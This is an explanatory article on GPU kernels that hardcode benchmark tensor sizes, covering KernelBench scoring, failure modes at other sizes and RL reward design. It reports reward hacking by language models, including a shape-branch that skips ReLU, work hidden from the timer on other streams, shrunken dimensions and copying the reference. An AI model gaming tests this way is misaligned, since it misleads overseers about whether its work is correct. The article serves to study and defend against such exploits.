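# GPU kernels that hardcode a benchmark's tensor sizes: how reward produces them, and how well tests at other sizes catch them

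## What does a kernel benchmark measure, and at which sizes?

A GPU kernel is a small program that runs on a graphics processing unit (GPU) in many parallel threads. Kernels do the arithmetic of machine learning, such as multiplying matrices or adding tensors. A tensor is an array of numbers with any number of dimensions, and its size (or shape) lists the length of each dimension, such as 4096 × 1024. Fast kernels save money and electricity but are hard to write, so researchers now use language models to write them. A kernel benchmark compares the output and running time of a model's kernel with those of ordinary code for the same operation. KernelBench, the most widely used benchmark of this kind, tests each task at only one size. A kernel with that size written into its code can therefore earn a full score but crash, slow down or return wrong numbers at other sizes.

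### How a kernel divides a tensor

In CUDA, NVIDIA's system for programming its GPUs, a kernel is a function that the CPU launches and the GPU executes. Many threads run it simultaneously, as NVIDIA's *Intro to CUDA C++* explains. They all run the same code, but each uses its own index to compute which elements of the tensor to handle.

NVIDIA's *Writing CUDA SIMT Kernels* describes threads grouped into blocks, which form a grid. The GPU assigns each block to one of its streaming multiprocessors, the units that do the computing. According to NVIDIA's *CUDA Refresher*, each multiprocessor has its own small shared memory, while the tensors sit in a much larger global memory. Global memory is slow, so much of kernel writing involves reading and writing it as rarely as possible.

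The tutorial for Triton, a Python-based language for writing kernels, gives the example of a 256-element vector split into blocks of 64, which makes exactly four blocks. With 250 elements, the last block would run six places past the end of the vector, so the code includes a mask, a condition that stops threads from accessing memory there. At 256 elements the mask has no effect, so a kernel without it would give the same answer.

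Matrices are usually divided into rectangles called tiles. A block of 16 × 16 threads can compute a 16 × 16 tile of the output, one element per thread. The number of tiles depends on the size of the matrix, and so does the best tile size. Large tiles reuse more of the data they load, but a small matrix cut into large tiles leaves much of the GPU idle. Someone who knows the matrix size in advance can choose the tile size to suit it.

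### One task, from prompt to score

Ouyang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *KernelBench*, put together 250 tasks: 100 single operations, 100 short sequences of operations that a single kernel might fuse, and 50 complete network architectures. Each task is a short PyTorch file. This one, slightly condensed, multiplies two matrices:

```python
class Model(nn.Module):
    def forward(self, A, B):
        return torch.matmul(A, B)

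M, N, K = 256, 256, 131072

def get_inputs():
    return [torch.randn(M, K), torch.randn(K, N)]

def get_init_inputs():
    return []
```

`Model` is the reference implementation, the plain code whose output a kernel must match and whose running time it must beat. `get_inputs()` produces the tensors for a run, and `get_init_inputs()` supplies the constructor's arguments, such as the number of channels in a convolution, though the constructor here takes none. Every call to `get_inputs()` draws new random numbers, but M, N and K are constants, so the first matrix is always 256 × 131072. Ouyang and colleagues deliberately fix the shape of the inputs and vary only the values.

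The language model receives the whole file, including the number 131072. Its prompt consists of a worked example that adds two 1 × 128 tensors, followed by the task and an instruction to write a faster class named `ModelNew`. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *KernelBench-Verified* that the prompt therefore exposes both the tensor sizes and the distribution of the values.

For this task, Ouyang and colleagues print one model's answer, a Python file containing CUDA source code as a string, which PyTorch compiles when the file runs. The kernel uses 256 blocks of 16 × 16 threads, and each thread computes one element of the 256 × 256 result by summing 131,072 products along the long dimension. The code reads M, N and K from the tensors each time it runs, so it would also work at other sizes. If the model had written 131072 as the end of the loop instead, that would be a hardcoded dimension,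 a number copied from the measured size (the size at which the benchmark tests and times the kernel) into a place where the code should read the actual size. The correctness check runs only at the measured size, so it would give the same result for both versions.

A model can use a benchmark's tensor sizes to design a kernel without hardcoding them. *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering*, by METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, reproduces a kernel by OpenAI's o1 model that finds the position of the smallest value in each column of a batch of matrices. The design in the kernel's comments is based on the task's own size. Using one block per column would take 4,096 blocks, while giving each block a tile of eight columns takes 512. One comment calls the code specialised for 256 rows, but the code reads all three dimensions from the tensor, loops over however many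 rows there are, and skips columns past the edge.

The evaluation then runs `Model` and `ModelNew` on five sets of random inputs and compares the outputs. Two numbers $x$ and $y$ count as equal when $|x - y| \le \text{atol} + \text{rtol}\cdot|y|$, where atol and rtol are an absolute and a relative tolerance. The tolerances are necessary because adding floating-point numbers in a different order can change the last digits. The first release set both tolerances to 0.01. The code now uses 0.0001 for 32-bit numbers and 0.01 for 16-bit ones, according to *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (Agarwal, Garg and Singhal, 2026).

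How strict the correctness check is depends on the task, and sometimes on its size. Softmax turns each row of a matrix into positive numbers that sum to 1. In KernelBench's softmax task, a row has 393,216 elements, so the average correct entry is about 2.5 millionths, so small that a tensor of zeros passes. One kernel in Agarwal and colleagues' results applied softmax to chunks of 1,024 elements instead of whole rows, so its rows summed to 384. It passed at 16-bit precision, and for two days they thought it was their best result.

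To check whether five inputs are enough, Ouyang and colleagues tested 100 generated kernels with 5 inputs and again with 100. Fifty kernels passed every test both times, and the 19 that returned wrong values failed every test both times. No kernel passed on some inputs and failed on others. This is decent evidence that testing more random values of the same kind would add little. It doesn't show whether the kernels work at other sizes, because all the inputs for a task had the same size.

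Speed comes next. After three warm-up runs the evaluation times 100 runs and takes the mean. The speedup is the reference's mean time divided by the kernel's, so a kernel that needs 1 millisecond where PyTorch needs 2 has a speedup of 2. To rank models on correctness and speed together, Ouyang and colleagues defined a score over all $N$ tasks (a different $N$ from the matrix dimension above):

$$\text{fast}_p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left(\text{correct}_i \wedge \text{speedup}_i > p\right)$$

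The score fast_p is the share of tasks whose kernel is correct and more than $p$ times as fast as the reference. For example, if one of four tasks has a wrong kernel and the other three have correct kernels with speedups of 0.8, 1.3 and 2.5, then fast_0 (the rate of correct answers) is 75%, fast_1 is 50% and fast_2 is 25%. Both conditions apply only to the measured size. A kernel with a speedup of 2.5 at 256 × 131072 may be slower than the reference at 4096 × 4096, and the score would be the same.

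The Scaling Intelligence Lab, a Stanford group, picked the benchmark's sizes by hand and deliberately restricted the correctness check to them. *KernelBench* explains that kernels tuned to particular sizes can be much faster than general ones, and that the project's purpose was to produce such specialised kernels cheaply and quickly. METR lists the fixed sizes among the benchmark's limitations, and calls them representative of some real uses but not all.

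### The score as reward and as selection signal

In reinforcement learning, the benchmark score becomes a reward, a number that the training algorithm uses to change the model's weights. The model writes several kernels for a task, and the benchmark compiles, checks and times them. The algorithm then adjusts the weights to make text like the better-scoring kernels more probable and text like the worse ones less probable. Scaling Intelligence Lab recommended GPU programming for this from the start, because a machine can measure both correctness and speed. Ouyang and colleagues add that thresholds below $p = 1$ are useful in training, since even a fraction of PyTorch's speed is an achievement. The Lab did not split the tasks into training and test sets, leaving that to users. Such a split tests the model on new tasks, but each one still comes with a single size, printed in the prompt. Because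 training changes the model itself, a habit that raised its scores, good or bad, can turn up in kernels for operations that were not part of training.

A search loop uses the same score but leaves the model's weights unchanged. The model proposes kernels, the benchmark scores them, and the score decides which kernel survives or which one the model revises next. METR's agent ran eight attempts at a time, up to 300 per problem for most models. Whenever an attempt ended, the agent started a new one from a finished attempt or the reference code, and the choice of starting point depended on speedup. Ouyang and colleagues tried simpler loops. Taking 100 independent samples per task instead of one raised DeepSeek-V3's fast_1 on the operator sequences from 4% to 37%. DeepSeek-R1 went from 36% to 72% on the same tasks over ten rounds of revision, in which the prompt reported errors, running times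 and a profile of where the time went. In such loops, only the chosen kernel is fitted to the measured size, not the model. Most of the published evidence on kernels that fail at other sizes comes from frozen models, so it shows what sampling and selection produce but cannot show what reinforcement learning would teach a model.

Search and training can overlap, because researchers can train a model on the solutions a search finds. METR fine-tuned GPT-4o on 1,200 of its agents' best solutions and closed almost all of the gap between that model and o3-mini on a set of harder tasks. This fine-tuning uses no reward, but it still trains the model toward what the benchmark favors, because benchmark scores determined which kernels went into the training data.

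### What KernelBench v0.1 changed

Tensor sizes were a large part of the Lab's later revision of the benchmark. Dozens of the original tasks finished in microseconds on an H100, NVIDIA's data-centre GPU. At that scale, the fixed time needed to launch a kernel can far exceed the time it spends computing, so a careful kernel can look no faster than a naive one. Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes using larger tensors and batches for the single operations and operator sequences, and smaller ones for tasks that ran longer than 15 milliseconds, with the aim that every task would take between 1 and 15 milliseconds.

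| Task | Time before | Time after |
|---|---|---|
| Square matrix multiplication | 0.347 ms | 3.81 ms |
| Batched matrix multiplication | 0.104 ms | 8.47 ms |
| ReLU activation | 0.013 ms | 6.97 ms |
| Sum reduction | 0.0148 ms | 5.41 ms |

The Lab also repaired tasks whose outputs hardly depended on their inputs. METR had excluded many of these tasks from its own study. The Lab then added an optional function that draws test values from several distributions, including heavy-tailed and strictly positive ones. The Lab says the default is still the normal distribution, but the ReLU task that Zhang and colleagues reprint draws uniform numbers between 0 and 1. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so the correct output for those inputs is the input itself.

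A benchmark can also check a kernel's measured time against the limits of the hardware. To multiply two 4096 × 4096 matrices of 16-bit numbers, a GPU must perform about 137 billion operations ($2N^3$ with $N = 4096$) and move about 96 megabytes ($3N^2$ numbers of two bytes each). An H100 needs at least 0.138 milliseconds for the operations and 0.029 for the traffic. A measured time below the larger of these means that the kernel skipped work or was mistimed. The check is good at catching kernels that do nothing, but it usually misses kernels with a hardcoded dimension, because they do all the work that the measured size requires.

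None of this gave any task a second size. The Lab reports one running time per problem before the change and one after, and describes no test at several sizes. Its news list includes "fixed problem sizes", but "fixed" there means repaired. In July 2026 Zhang and colleagues printed the ReLU task with a single input of 4096 × 393216, and the softmax task that Agarwal and colleagues examined in September has the same dimensions. In *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, Sarkar (2026) reviewed benchmarks related to KernelBench and the agent systems built on them, including TritonBench and GEAK, which test kernels written in Triton, and found none that varied the input size when scoring correctness.

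## How does a hardcoded dimension break a kernel at other sizes?

A kernel built around one size can go wrong in three ways at another. It may raise an exception or fail to compile, run normally but return wrong numbers, or return the right numbers but take longer than it should. Often the cause is a hardcoded dimension, such as a loop that always ends at 4096. Sometimes the code contains no such number but relies on a property of the benchmark's size, such as divisibility by 256.

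### A row sum, worked through

Suppose a kernel adds up a row of n numbers, and the benchmark tests it only at n = 4096. Each thread handles one element:

```cuda
int i = blockIdx.x * 256 + threadIdx.x;   // which element is mine?
atomicAdd(out, x[i]);                     // add it to the total

row_sum<<<n / 256, 256>>>(x, out);        // launch n/256 blocks of 256 threads
```

C++ drops the remainder when it divides whole numbers. At n = 4096, the last line launches 16 blocks, or 4,096 threads, and the sum is right. At n = 1000, the exact quotient is about 3.9, so the line launches 3 blocks, which read 768 elements and miss the other 232. If the values are uniform between 0 and 1, they average one half, so the kernel returns a plausible sum of about 384 without crashing, when the true sum is about 500.

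The usual remedy is to round the number of blocks up. NVIDIA recommends adding one less than the block size before dividing, which gives `(n + 255) / 256` here. At n = 1000 that launches 4 blocks, or 1,024 threads, and 24 of them have no element to add. Without a tail mask, they read the 24 numbers past the end of the row. If the row is part of a larger matrix, those numbers come from the start of the next row, and the sum comes out near 512.

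If nothing follows the row, the threads read whatever is in memory there. PyTorch reserves GPU memory in multiples of 512 bytes, so a tensor of 1,000 four-byte numbers takes up 4,096 bytes, enough for exactly 1,024 numbers. The extra reads therefore cause no error, and the result depends on what an earlier operation left behind. If it left zeros, the sum is correct, so the same kernel may pass a test on one run and fail it on another.

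The tail mask is one condition:

```cuda
if (i < n) atomicAdd(out, x[i]);
```

With a mask, the idle threads in the last block add hardly any running time. But a mask can't help when the grid has too few blocks to cover the data. NVIDIA's *CUDA C++ Programming Guide* contains an example that adds two N × N matrices in blocks of 16 × 16 threads. The kernel has a mask, but the launch code computes N / 16 blocks in each direction, rounded down. At N = 1000 that gives 62 blocks each way, which cover 992 rows and 992 columns, so the kernel never writes 15,936 of the million results. NVIDIA explains below the code that the example assumes even division for simplicity, so anyone who copies only the code will miss the assumption.

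Turning the sum into a mean can add a separate error:

```cuda
float mean = total / 4096.0f;             // should be total / n
```

Even with the grid and mask repaired, so that the total at n = 1000 is correctly 500, this line gives a mean of 0.122 instead of 0.5. With the original grid, it would give 0.094. A kernel can easily contain both faults, and repairing one doesn't repair the other.

### Fixed loops and fixed buffers

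With the 131072 from KernelBench's matrix multiplication task hardcoded, a kernel's main loop would look like this:

```cuda
for (int k = 0; k < 131072; k++)          // should be k < K
    acc += A[row * K + k] * B[k * N + col];
```

If the inner dimension K doubles to 262,144, the loop stops halfway and every result lacks half its products. If K shrinks to 100,000, the loop runs 31,072 steps too far, reading into the next row of A and past the end of B. This produces a wrong number or, if an address lies outside the memory the program has reserved, an error. A constant loop bound is correct for only one value of K, so testing almost any other value reveals the problem.

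Buffers behave differently. A kernel often copies a row into shared memory before working on it:

```cuda
__shared__ float buf[4096];
for (int j = threadIdx.x; j < n; j += 256) buf[j] = x[j];
```

The kernel is correct for rows of up to 4,096 numbers, which is all its buffer can hold. With a row of 8,192, the loop writes 4,096 numbers past the end of the buffer. CUDA doesn't check these writes against the array's length, so they may overwrite another array that the same block uses, or they may stop the program. Some kernels check the size first and raise an exception if the input is too large. *AgentKernelArena* (Younesian, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes agent-written kernels with room for 32 rows that did this on larger inputs.

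Making the buffer as long as the row works only while the row fits in shared memory, which is small. A general kernel has to process longer rows in pieces, which requires a different design rather than just a different number. Even carefully written kernels sometimes don't do this. Triton's *Fused Softmax*, a tutorial kernel, works only on matrices whose rows fit in the GPU's on-chip memory, and the tutorial states that limit at the start.

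Thread block size can impose a similar hidden limit. Current GPUs allow at most 1,024 threads per block, so a kernel that gives each element of a row its own thread within a single block works for rows of up to 1,024 elements but cannot launch for longer ones.

### Loading four numbers at a time

A GPU can read four 4-byte numbers with a single 16-byte instruction. NVIDIA's *CUDA Pro Tip* on these vectorized loads recommends them in almost all cases, because they cut the number of instructions and make better use of the memory bandwidth. In code, a kernel treats the row as an array of `float4` values, each containing four numbers:

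```cuda
const float4* v = reinterpret_cast<const float4*>(row);
for (int j = threadIdx.x; j < n / 4; j += 256) { float4 q = v[j]; /* ... */ }
```

This code makes two assumptions about size. The first is that n is a multiple of 4. In a single row of 1,001 numbers, the loop makes 250 loads of four numbers each and silently skips the last number. NVIDIA's version has a few extra lines in which one thread handles the leftover numbers.

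The other assumption is that every row starts at an address divisible by 16. In a matrix with 1,001 columns, the second row starts 4,004 bytes after the first, which is not a multiple of 16. GPUs have no unaligned loads, according to Aalto University's course on parallel programming, so attempting one crashes the kernel. Handling the leftovers doesn't prevent this, so the kernel needs another way to read misaligned rows.

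A compiler can avoid the crash if it chooses the instructions itself. Modular's *Why Alignment Matters* describes a compiler that uses the wide load only where it can prove the address is aligned, and otherwise uses four ordinary loads. This fallback gives the correct answer but issues four times as many load instructions. The cast in the code above rules it out, because it makes the compiler assume the address is aligned.

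### Blocks that must be a power of two

Triton kernels work on whole blocks of elements at once, and a kernel usually creates the positions within a block with `tl.arange`. The end of that range must be a power of two, according to Triton's documentation. A kernel whose block is exactly as long as the row therefore works at 4,096 and does not compile at 1,000:

```python
cols = tl.arange(0, 4096)   # compiles
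cols = tl.arange(0, 1000)   # does not compile
```

This failure is loud, and the standard repair is easy. The code rounds the block up to the next power of two, here 1,024, and masks the 24 extra positions. But those positions still take part in the arithmetic, so each needs a value that leaves the result unchanged. For a sum that value is 0. For softmax, which exponentiates every number and divides by the total, it is minus infinity, because the exponential of minus infinity is 0:

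```python
row = tl.load(x + cols, mask=cols < n, other=-float('inf'))
```

Filling with zeros instead is an easy mistake. Suppose a row containing 1, 2 and 3 is loaded into a block of four. Softmax first subtracts the maximum, so the correct total is $e^{-2} + e^{-1} + e^{0} \approx 1.503$. The padded zero adds $e^{-3} \approx 0.050$ to that total. The three outputs then sum to 0.968 instead of 1, and the largest is 0.644 instead of 0.665. Sarkar planted this fault in a test kernel, which failed on rows of 3 but passed on rows of 256, which need no padding.

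Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report almost the same mistake by a language model in *KernelBenchX*, a benchmark of Triton kernels. The task was to exponentiate a tensor and take the mean. The kernel came from GEAK, an agent system that here ran a frozen DeepSeek model. It had a mask but filled the masked positions with 0 before exponentiating, so each one added 1 to the sum. With 1,000 elements in a block of 1,024, the mean would be 0.024 too high. The kernel compiled, and Wang and colleagues point out that every line follows a normal Triton pattern and only the combination is wrong. Such systems seem to have a lot of trouble with masks. Of 352 successive revisions GEAK made to its kernels, 101 mainly fixed a mask.

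### A branch on the measured size

A kernel can also check for the measured size and do something special there. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote one for KernelBench's ReLU task, whose test inputs contain no negative numbers. Zhang and colleagues describe code that compares the input's size with the benchmark's and, if they match, returns the input unchanged. In outline:

```python
if x.shape == (4096, 393216):
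    return x                # correct only if nothing is negative
return relu_kernel(x)
```

The kernel scored a speedup of 374 by skipping the computation. If the code after the branch is a proper ReLU, this kernel reverses the usual pattern: it is right at every size except the benchmark's, where it is wrong for any tensor with a negative entry. Tests at other sizes would therefore miss the error, and catching it would require a test with negative values at the benchmark's size.

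Branching on tensor size is harmless when both paths compute the right answer. A kernel can use a fast version for the benchmark's size and general code for all others, which then only run slower. Whether it can leave out the general code depends on which sizes it is supposed to support.

### Why sizes like 4096 hide so many faults

Programmers usually choose powers of two for block sizes, such as 64, 256 or 1,024. If a tensor dimension is also a power of two and at least as large as the block, it is an exact multiple of the block size. The last block is then full, rounding up and rounding down give the same number of blocks, and a missing mask or a wrong fill value has no effect. Matrix rows also start at aligned addresses, as long as they have at least four numbers. So tests at 4,096 and 8,192 both miss all of these faults.

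This can happen even when the size isn't a power of two. KernelBench's softmax and ReLU tasks have rows of 393,216 numbers, which is 3 × 131,072 and so a multiple of every power of two up to 131,072. A kernel using any ordinary block size can therefore leave out the tail mask and still give correct results at this size.

How much a test at a new size reveals depends on which numbers divide that size evenly. The table shows this for kernels that each have a single fault and were built for a matrix with rows of 4,096 numbers.

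| Fault | Rows of 8,192 | Rows of 1,000 | Rows of 1,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop always ends at 4,096 | Wrong | Wrong or error | Wrong or error |
| Shared buffer for 4,096 numbers | Wrong or error | Right | Right |
| Grid rounded down, blocks of 256 | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Grid rounded up, no tail mask | Right | Wrong or error | Wrong or error |
| Loads of four numbers only | Right | Right | Error |
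| Triton block as long as the row | Right | Error | Error |
| Mean always divided by 4,096 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

A row of 1,000 elements reveals five of the seven faults. It misses the vectorized loads because 1,000 is a multiple of 4, and it misses the buffer because the row is too short to overflow it. An odd length such as 1,001 is better because it leaves a remainder for every even block size, but no length below 4,096 can reveal the buffer fault. The test sizes in Triton's tutorials are chosen to leave remainders. *Vector Addition* checks its kernel on 98,432 elements, which leaves 128 for the last block of 1,024, and the softmax tutorial uses a 1,823 × 781 matrix, with both dimensions odd. But 98,432 is a multiple of 128, so the *Vector Addition* test would miss a missing mask in a kernel with blocks of 128.

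*Test-Input Generation for Tensor Programs* (Sarkar, 2026) measured how much the choice of test sizes matters. Its deliberately faulty kernels included two softmax kernels that mishandled the tail. Tests at sizes 128, 256 and 512 caught neither kernel in eight runs each. Tests at sizes 1, 3 and 7 caught one in all eight runs and the other in five. One likely reason for the three misses is that 1 is a power of two, so a row of length 1 needs no padding. Because Sarkar planted the faults, the figures show which sizes reveal them but don't measure how often language models write them.

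Small test sizes also make the error easier to detect. Suppose the row-sum kernel divides by the true n but still rounds its grid down. At n = 1000, it returns a mean of 0.384 instead of 0.5. At n = 1,000,001, it drops only the last 65 numbers, and the mean is off by about 0.00003. That error is within KernelBench's tolerance for 32-bit numbers, so the kernel would pass the test even though this size triggers the fault.

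But small sizes can hide faults too. One of Sarkar's kernels multiplies matrices but overwrites its running total at each step instead of adding to it, so the answer is still right when there is only one step. Another kernel computes attention, the operation language models use to relate words to each other, but leaves out a division by $\sqrt{D}$, where D is the length of the vectors it compares. At D = 1 that division changes nothing. Tests at sizes 1, 3 and 7 caught this fault in a quarter of the runs, while tests at a mixture of small and ordinary sizes caught it in half.

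Some faults don't depend on size. A kernel for leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small constant, is wrong at every size if it uses 0.1 instead of 0.01. All seven of Sarkar's ways of generating inputs caught this error every time. But a shortcut that works only for positive values can pass at any number of sizes if the test never includes a negative value.

### Errors, slow answers and wrong answers

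A failure that raises an error is the least dangerous of the three outcomes. It can still take down a service, but it stops the program before a wrong number reaches anything else, and the error message often names the cause. However, the CPU carries on with other work while the GPU runs a kernel, so the error may appear only when a later operation checks for one.

Reads past the end of a tensor often raise no error. NVIDIA has a separate tool, memcheck, that detects out-of-bounds and misaligned accesses. Memcheck is less reliable with PyTorch, which requests memory from CUDA in large pieces and divides them among tensors itself, so it can miss a read that runs from one tensor into another.

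A slow but correct answer wastes time and electricity, though the loss can be small. Triton's softmax processes 1,389 gigabytes per second with rows of 4,096 numbers and 1,332 with rows of 4,224, about 4% less, because the longer row needs a block of 8,192 that is nearly half padding. In the same benchmark, PyTorch's built-in softmax, which handles any size, loses 22% between rows of 2,048 and rows of 2,176. Some slowdown at a new size is therefore normal even for general code, and is weak evidence of a hardcoded dimension on its own. The loss grows when the hardcoded size fits the data badly. A kernel that always uses blocks of 4,096 and masks them correctly leaves three quarters of each block idle on rows of 1,000.

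A silent wrong answer is the most dangerous failure in use. A sum of 384 has the right type and a plausible value, so the next operation uses it without raising an error. In a large neural network, the mistake might show up only as slightly worse output, far from the kernel that caused it. *TENSURE* (2026), which presents a tool for testing compilers that generate tensor code, also distinguishes crashes from runs that finish with different answers, and treats the different answers as the most critical.

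Such errors also survive ordinary testing. *The Output-Space Hypothesis* (Biberstein, Devietti and Naik, 2026) examined 6,988 AI-written CUDA kernels that had all matched their references on random inputs. Its tool checks one output position for all possible inputs, whereas a normal test checks every position for one input. It found 600 faulty kernels, about 9% of the total. These faults were not specifically about size, so the figure doesn't estimate how many kernels hardcode a dimension.

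One extra line can turn a silent wrong answer into a loud failure:

```cuda
TORCH_CHECK(n == 4096, "this kernel supports only n = 4096");
```

The check takes almost no time to run. It stops the kernel from returning 384 for a sum of 500, though it doesn't make the kernel work at any new size. A benchmark that only runs the kernel at 4,096 gives the same score with or without the check.

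## Why does reward favour a kernel built for one size?

A KernelBench score depends only on the measured size, so reinforcement learning on that score does not reward a model for writing kernels that work at other sizes. If hardcoding a dimension makes a kernel even slightly faster, training favours the hardcoded version.

### The reward and a worked example

Call the measured size $n_0$. A typical reward for a kernel $k$ is

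$$R(k) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } k \text{ is wrong at } n_0 \\ f\left(\dfrac{T_{\text{ref}}(n_0)}{T_k(n_0)}\right) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $T_{\text{ref}}$ and $T_k$ are the running times of the reference and the kernel, and $f$ grows with the speedup. Every quantity in the formula comes from runs at $n_0$, so two kernels with the same output and running time at that size get the same reward, even if one of them crashes at every other size.

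*Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025) used a reward of this kind to train a 32-billion-parameter model on 180 KernelBench tasks. A wrong kernel scores 0, and a correct one scores 0.3 plus its speedup. The 0.3 bonus is a compromise, because with a bonus of 1 the model focused on correctness and didn't explore speedups enough, and with no bonus the reward stopped rising.

Kevin's training algorithm, GRPO, compares a group of kernels written for the same task. It calculates each kernel's advantage by subtracting the group's mean score from the kernel's score and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Training makes the model more likely to produce kernels with a positive advantage and less likely to produce those with a negative one.

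Suppose a model writes four kernels that sum a row of 4,096 numbers. Two read the row's length when they run. The other two have 4096 as a constant loop bound, which makes them 10% faster. With Kevin's scoring, the invented example works out like this:

| Kernel | Speedup at 4,096 | Result at 1,000 | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 1.0 | Right | 1.3 | −1 |
| General | 1.0 | Right | 1.3 | −1 |
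| Constant bound | 1.1 | Wrong | 1.4 | +1 |
| Constant bound | 1.1 | Wrong | 1.4 | +1 |

Training makes the two kernels that work at every size less probable. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, even a 1% speedup would produce the same advantages, provided that timing noise didn't obscure it. If the benchmark also ran the kernels at size 1,000 and gave incorrect ones a score of 0, the signs of the advantages would swap.

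The effect is weaker when some kernels fail at the measured size. If two kernels are general, one has a constant bound and one is wrong, the scores are 1.3, 1.3, 1.4 and 0. The advantages are about +0.52, +0.52, +0.69 and −1.73, so training reinforces all three working kernels, and it reinforces the one with the constant bound only a little more than the others. Small differences in speed therefore matter most once a model gets most of its kernels right.

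Hardcoding a size can also raise the reward without any speedup. Kevin's training samples 16 answers at a time, and if only one of them passes, its advantage is $\sqrt{15} \approx 3.9$, whatever its speed. Baronio and colleagues blame this effect for the exploits they saw in weaker models: when a model can't write a correct kernel, only answers that cheat earn a positive reward, and training reinforces them strongly. The same could happen with hardcoded dimensions. A kernel for one convenient size needs no tail mask and has fewer places for bugs, so it may be the only one in its group that passes.

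Even when the model can revise its kernels, all the scores in its reward come from one size. Kevin writes up to four successive versions during training, and each version's reward includes 40% of the next version's score, 16% of the one after that, and so on. If a general first draft scores 1.3 and a second version with a constant bound scores 1.4, the draft's reward is 1.3 + 0.4 × 1.4 = 1.86. The draft is therefore rewarded for leading to the constant.

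### How much a small speedup is worth

Other systems use different functions of speedup. *CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the speedup itself. *DR. KERNEL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds 1 for correctness to a speedup capped at 3. It later adds the share of GPU time spent in the model's own kernels, to discourage kernels that replace only a trivial step.

Dai, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CUDA Agent*, use fixed steps. A wrong kernel gets −1 and a correct one gets 1. The reward rises to 2 if the kernel takes over 5% less time than ordinary PyTorch, and to 3 if it also takes over 5% less than torch.compile, PyTorch's optimising compiler. Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, squeeze the reward for a correct kernel into the range from 0 to 1 with

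$$R = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(1 + \text{speedup} - 1.8)}}$$

The next table shows the reward each system gives a correct kernel with and without a 10% speed gain. It leaves out Dr. Kernel's GPU-time term. For CUDA Agent, it assumes that the kernel already beats ordinary PyTorch comfortably and that the 10% is relative to torch.compile.

| System | Reward at speedup 1.0 | Reward at speedup 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
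| Kevin | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| CUDA-L1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Dr. Kernel | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| CUDA Agent | 2 | 3 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-5 | 0.55 | 0.57 |

All five give the faster kernel a higher reward, but the strength of the incentive differs. For the fine-tuned GPT-5, correctness adds far more reward than a 10% gain in speed. Training raised the share of correct kernels from 43.7% to 77.0%, but the average speedup over PyTorch's compiler only from 0.73 to 0.81. Tehrani and colleagues partly attribute the modest gain in speed to their choice of reward. Dr. Kernel's algorithm subtracts the average score of the other kernels in the group but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. In the example of two general and two constant kernels, its advantages would be about ±0.07 instead of ±1.

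In CUDA Agent, the 10% affects the reward only near a threshold. A kernel that is twice as fast as both baselines earns a reward of 3 with or without a constant. When Dai and colleagues trained with this capped, stepped reward, the average speedup over torch.compile was 2.11, compared with 1.25 when they used the raw speedup as the reward.

CUDA-L1 measures time carefully enough to reward very small speedups. It runs each candidate against the reference for 30 minutes, which gives between tens of thousands and a million comparisons, and rounds the speedup to two decimals. This protects training from noise, but it also lets a hardcoded constant that makes a kernel 2% faster reliably earn a higher reward.

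High-scoring kernels also influence CUDA-L1 through its prompts. Each prompt contains two earlier kernels with their scores, and the system is more likely to choose fast ones. The model has to explain why one is faster before it writes a new kernel. It can therefore copy a hardcoded dimension from an example, in addition to learning it through weight updates. A frozen model in a search loop can also copy hardcoded dimensions from earlier kernels.

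Constants can speed up a kernel by much more than 10%. Baronio and colleagues describe how the model Kevin worked on a three-dimensional convolution, which slides a small window over its input. Kevin's fourth version had a speedup of 1.19, and two more revisions made no measurable difference. In the seventh, Kevin made the window's width a constant that the compiler knew in advance. The compiler could then unroll the three loops over the window, writing out their steps instead of counting through them, and the speedup rose to 1.93. The final code also uses a faster, less exact maths setting that the first version lacked, so the constant may not explain the whole gain.

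The Python code for that kernel takes the window's width from the model's settings and inserts it before compiling, and the kernel still reads the input's dimensions when it runs. A different width would produce a different, correct kernel, so no dimension is hardcoded in the harmful sense. But the speedup and the reward would have been the same if Kevin had written the number directly into the code.

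### The exploits that developers found and blocked

The developers of these systems know that models exploit rewards, and most of them describe what their own models tried.

| System | Exploits reported | Main checks |
|---|---|---|
| Kevin | Copying the reference, inheriting from it, falling back on it after an error, leaving the costly step to PyTorch | Zero reward for code that contains certain PyTorch calls or keywords |
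| CUDA-L1 | Work hidden from the timer, delayed computation, smaller dimensions, stored results | Timing of all work, inspection of outputs, a second model that reviews sudden jumps in reward |
| Dr. Kernel | Copying the reference, kernels that never run, skipping work in PyTorch's training mode | A record of which kernels actually run |
| CUDA Agent | Lists safeguards rather than incidents | Protected test scripts, a ban on PyTorch fallbacks, no web access |
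| Fine-tuned GPT-5 | Calling PyTorch's own operation, kernels that only copy data or add zero, unused results, kernels that never run | Analysis of whether the code can reach the kernel, GPT-5 as a judge |

KernelBench's timer measured only one stream, a queue of work on the GPU, and 82 of CUDA-L1's 250 kernels exploited this by moving work to other streams. This made the average speedup appear to be 18x. Li and colleagues changed the timer to wait for every stream. In another exploit, the CUDA-L1 model reduced values such as the batch size so that its code had less to compute. The prompt now requires all dimensions to match the reference, which forbids shrinking the problem but still allows a kernel to hardcode the correct dimensions.

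Baronio and colleagues also found that KernelBench could pass a kernel that computed only part of its output. The benchmark ran the reference first, and the new kernel's output could then occupy the same memory, which still contained the correct answer. They fixed this by running the new kernel first.

*TritonRL* (2025), another system for training models to write Triton kernels, uses a language model to judge whether a kernel cheats. Liu and colleagues consider such judges imprecise. They instead record every Triton kernel that runs, and count a candidate as wrong if it runs none. Penalising cheating in the reward can reduce it. During training with this check, the share of cheating kernels on KernelBench's operator sequences fell from about 20% to 3%. In an otherwise similar run without the check, progress stopped after about 50 steps.

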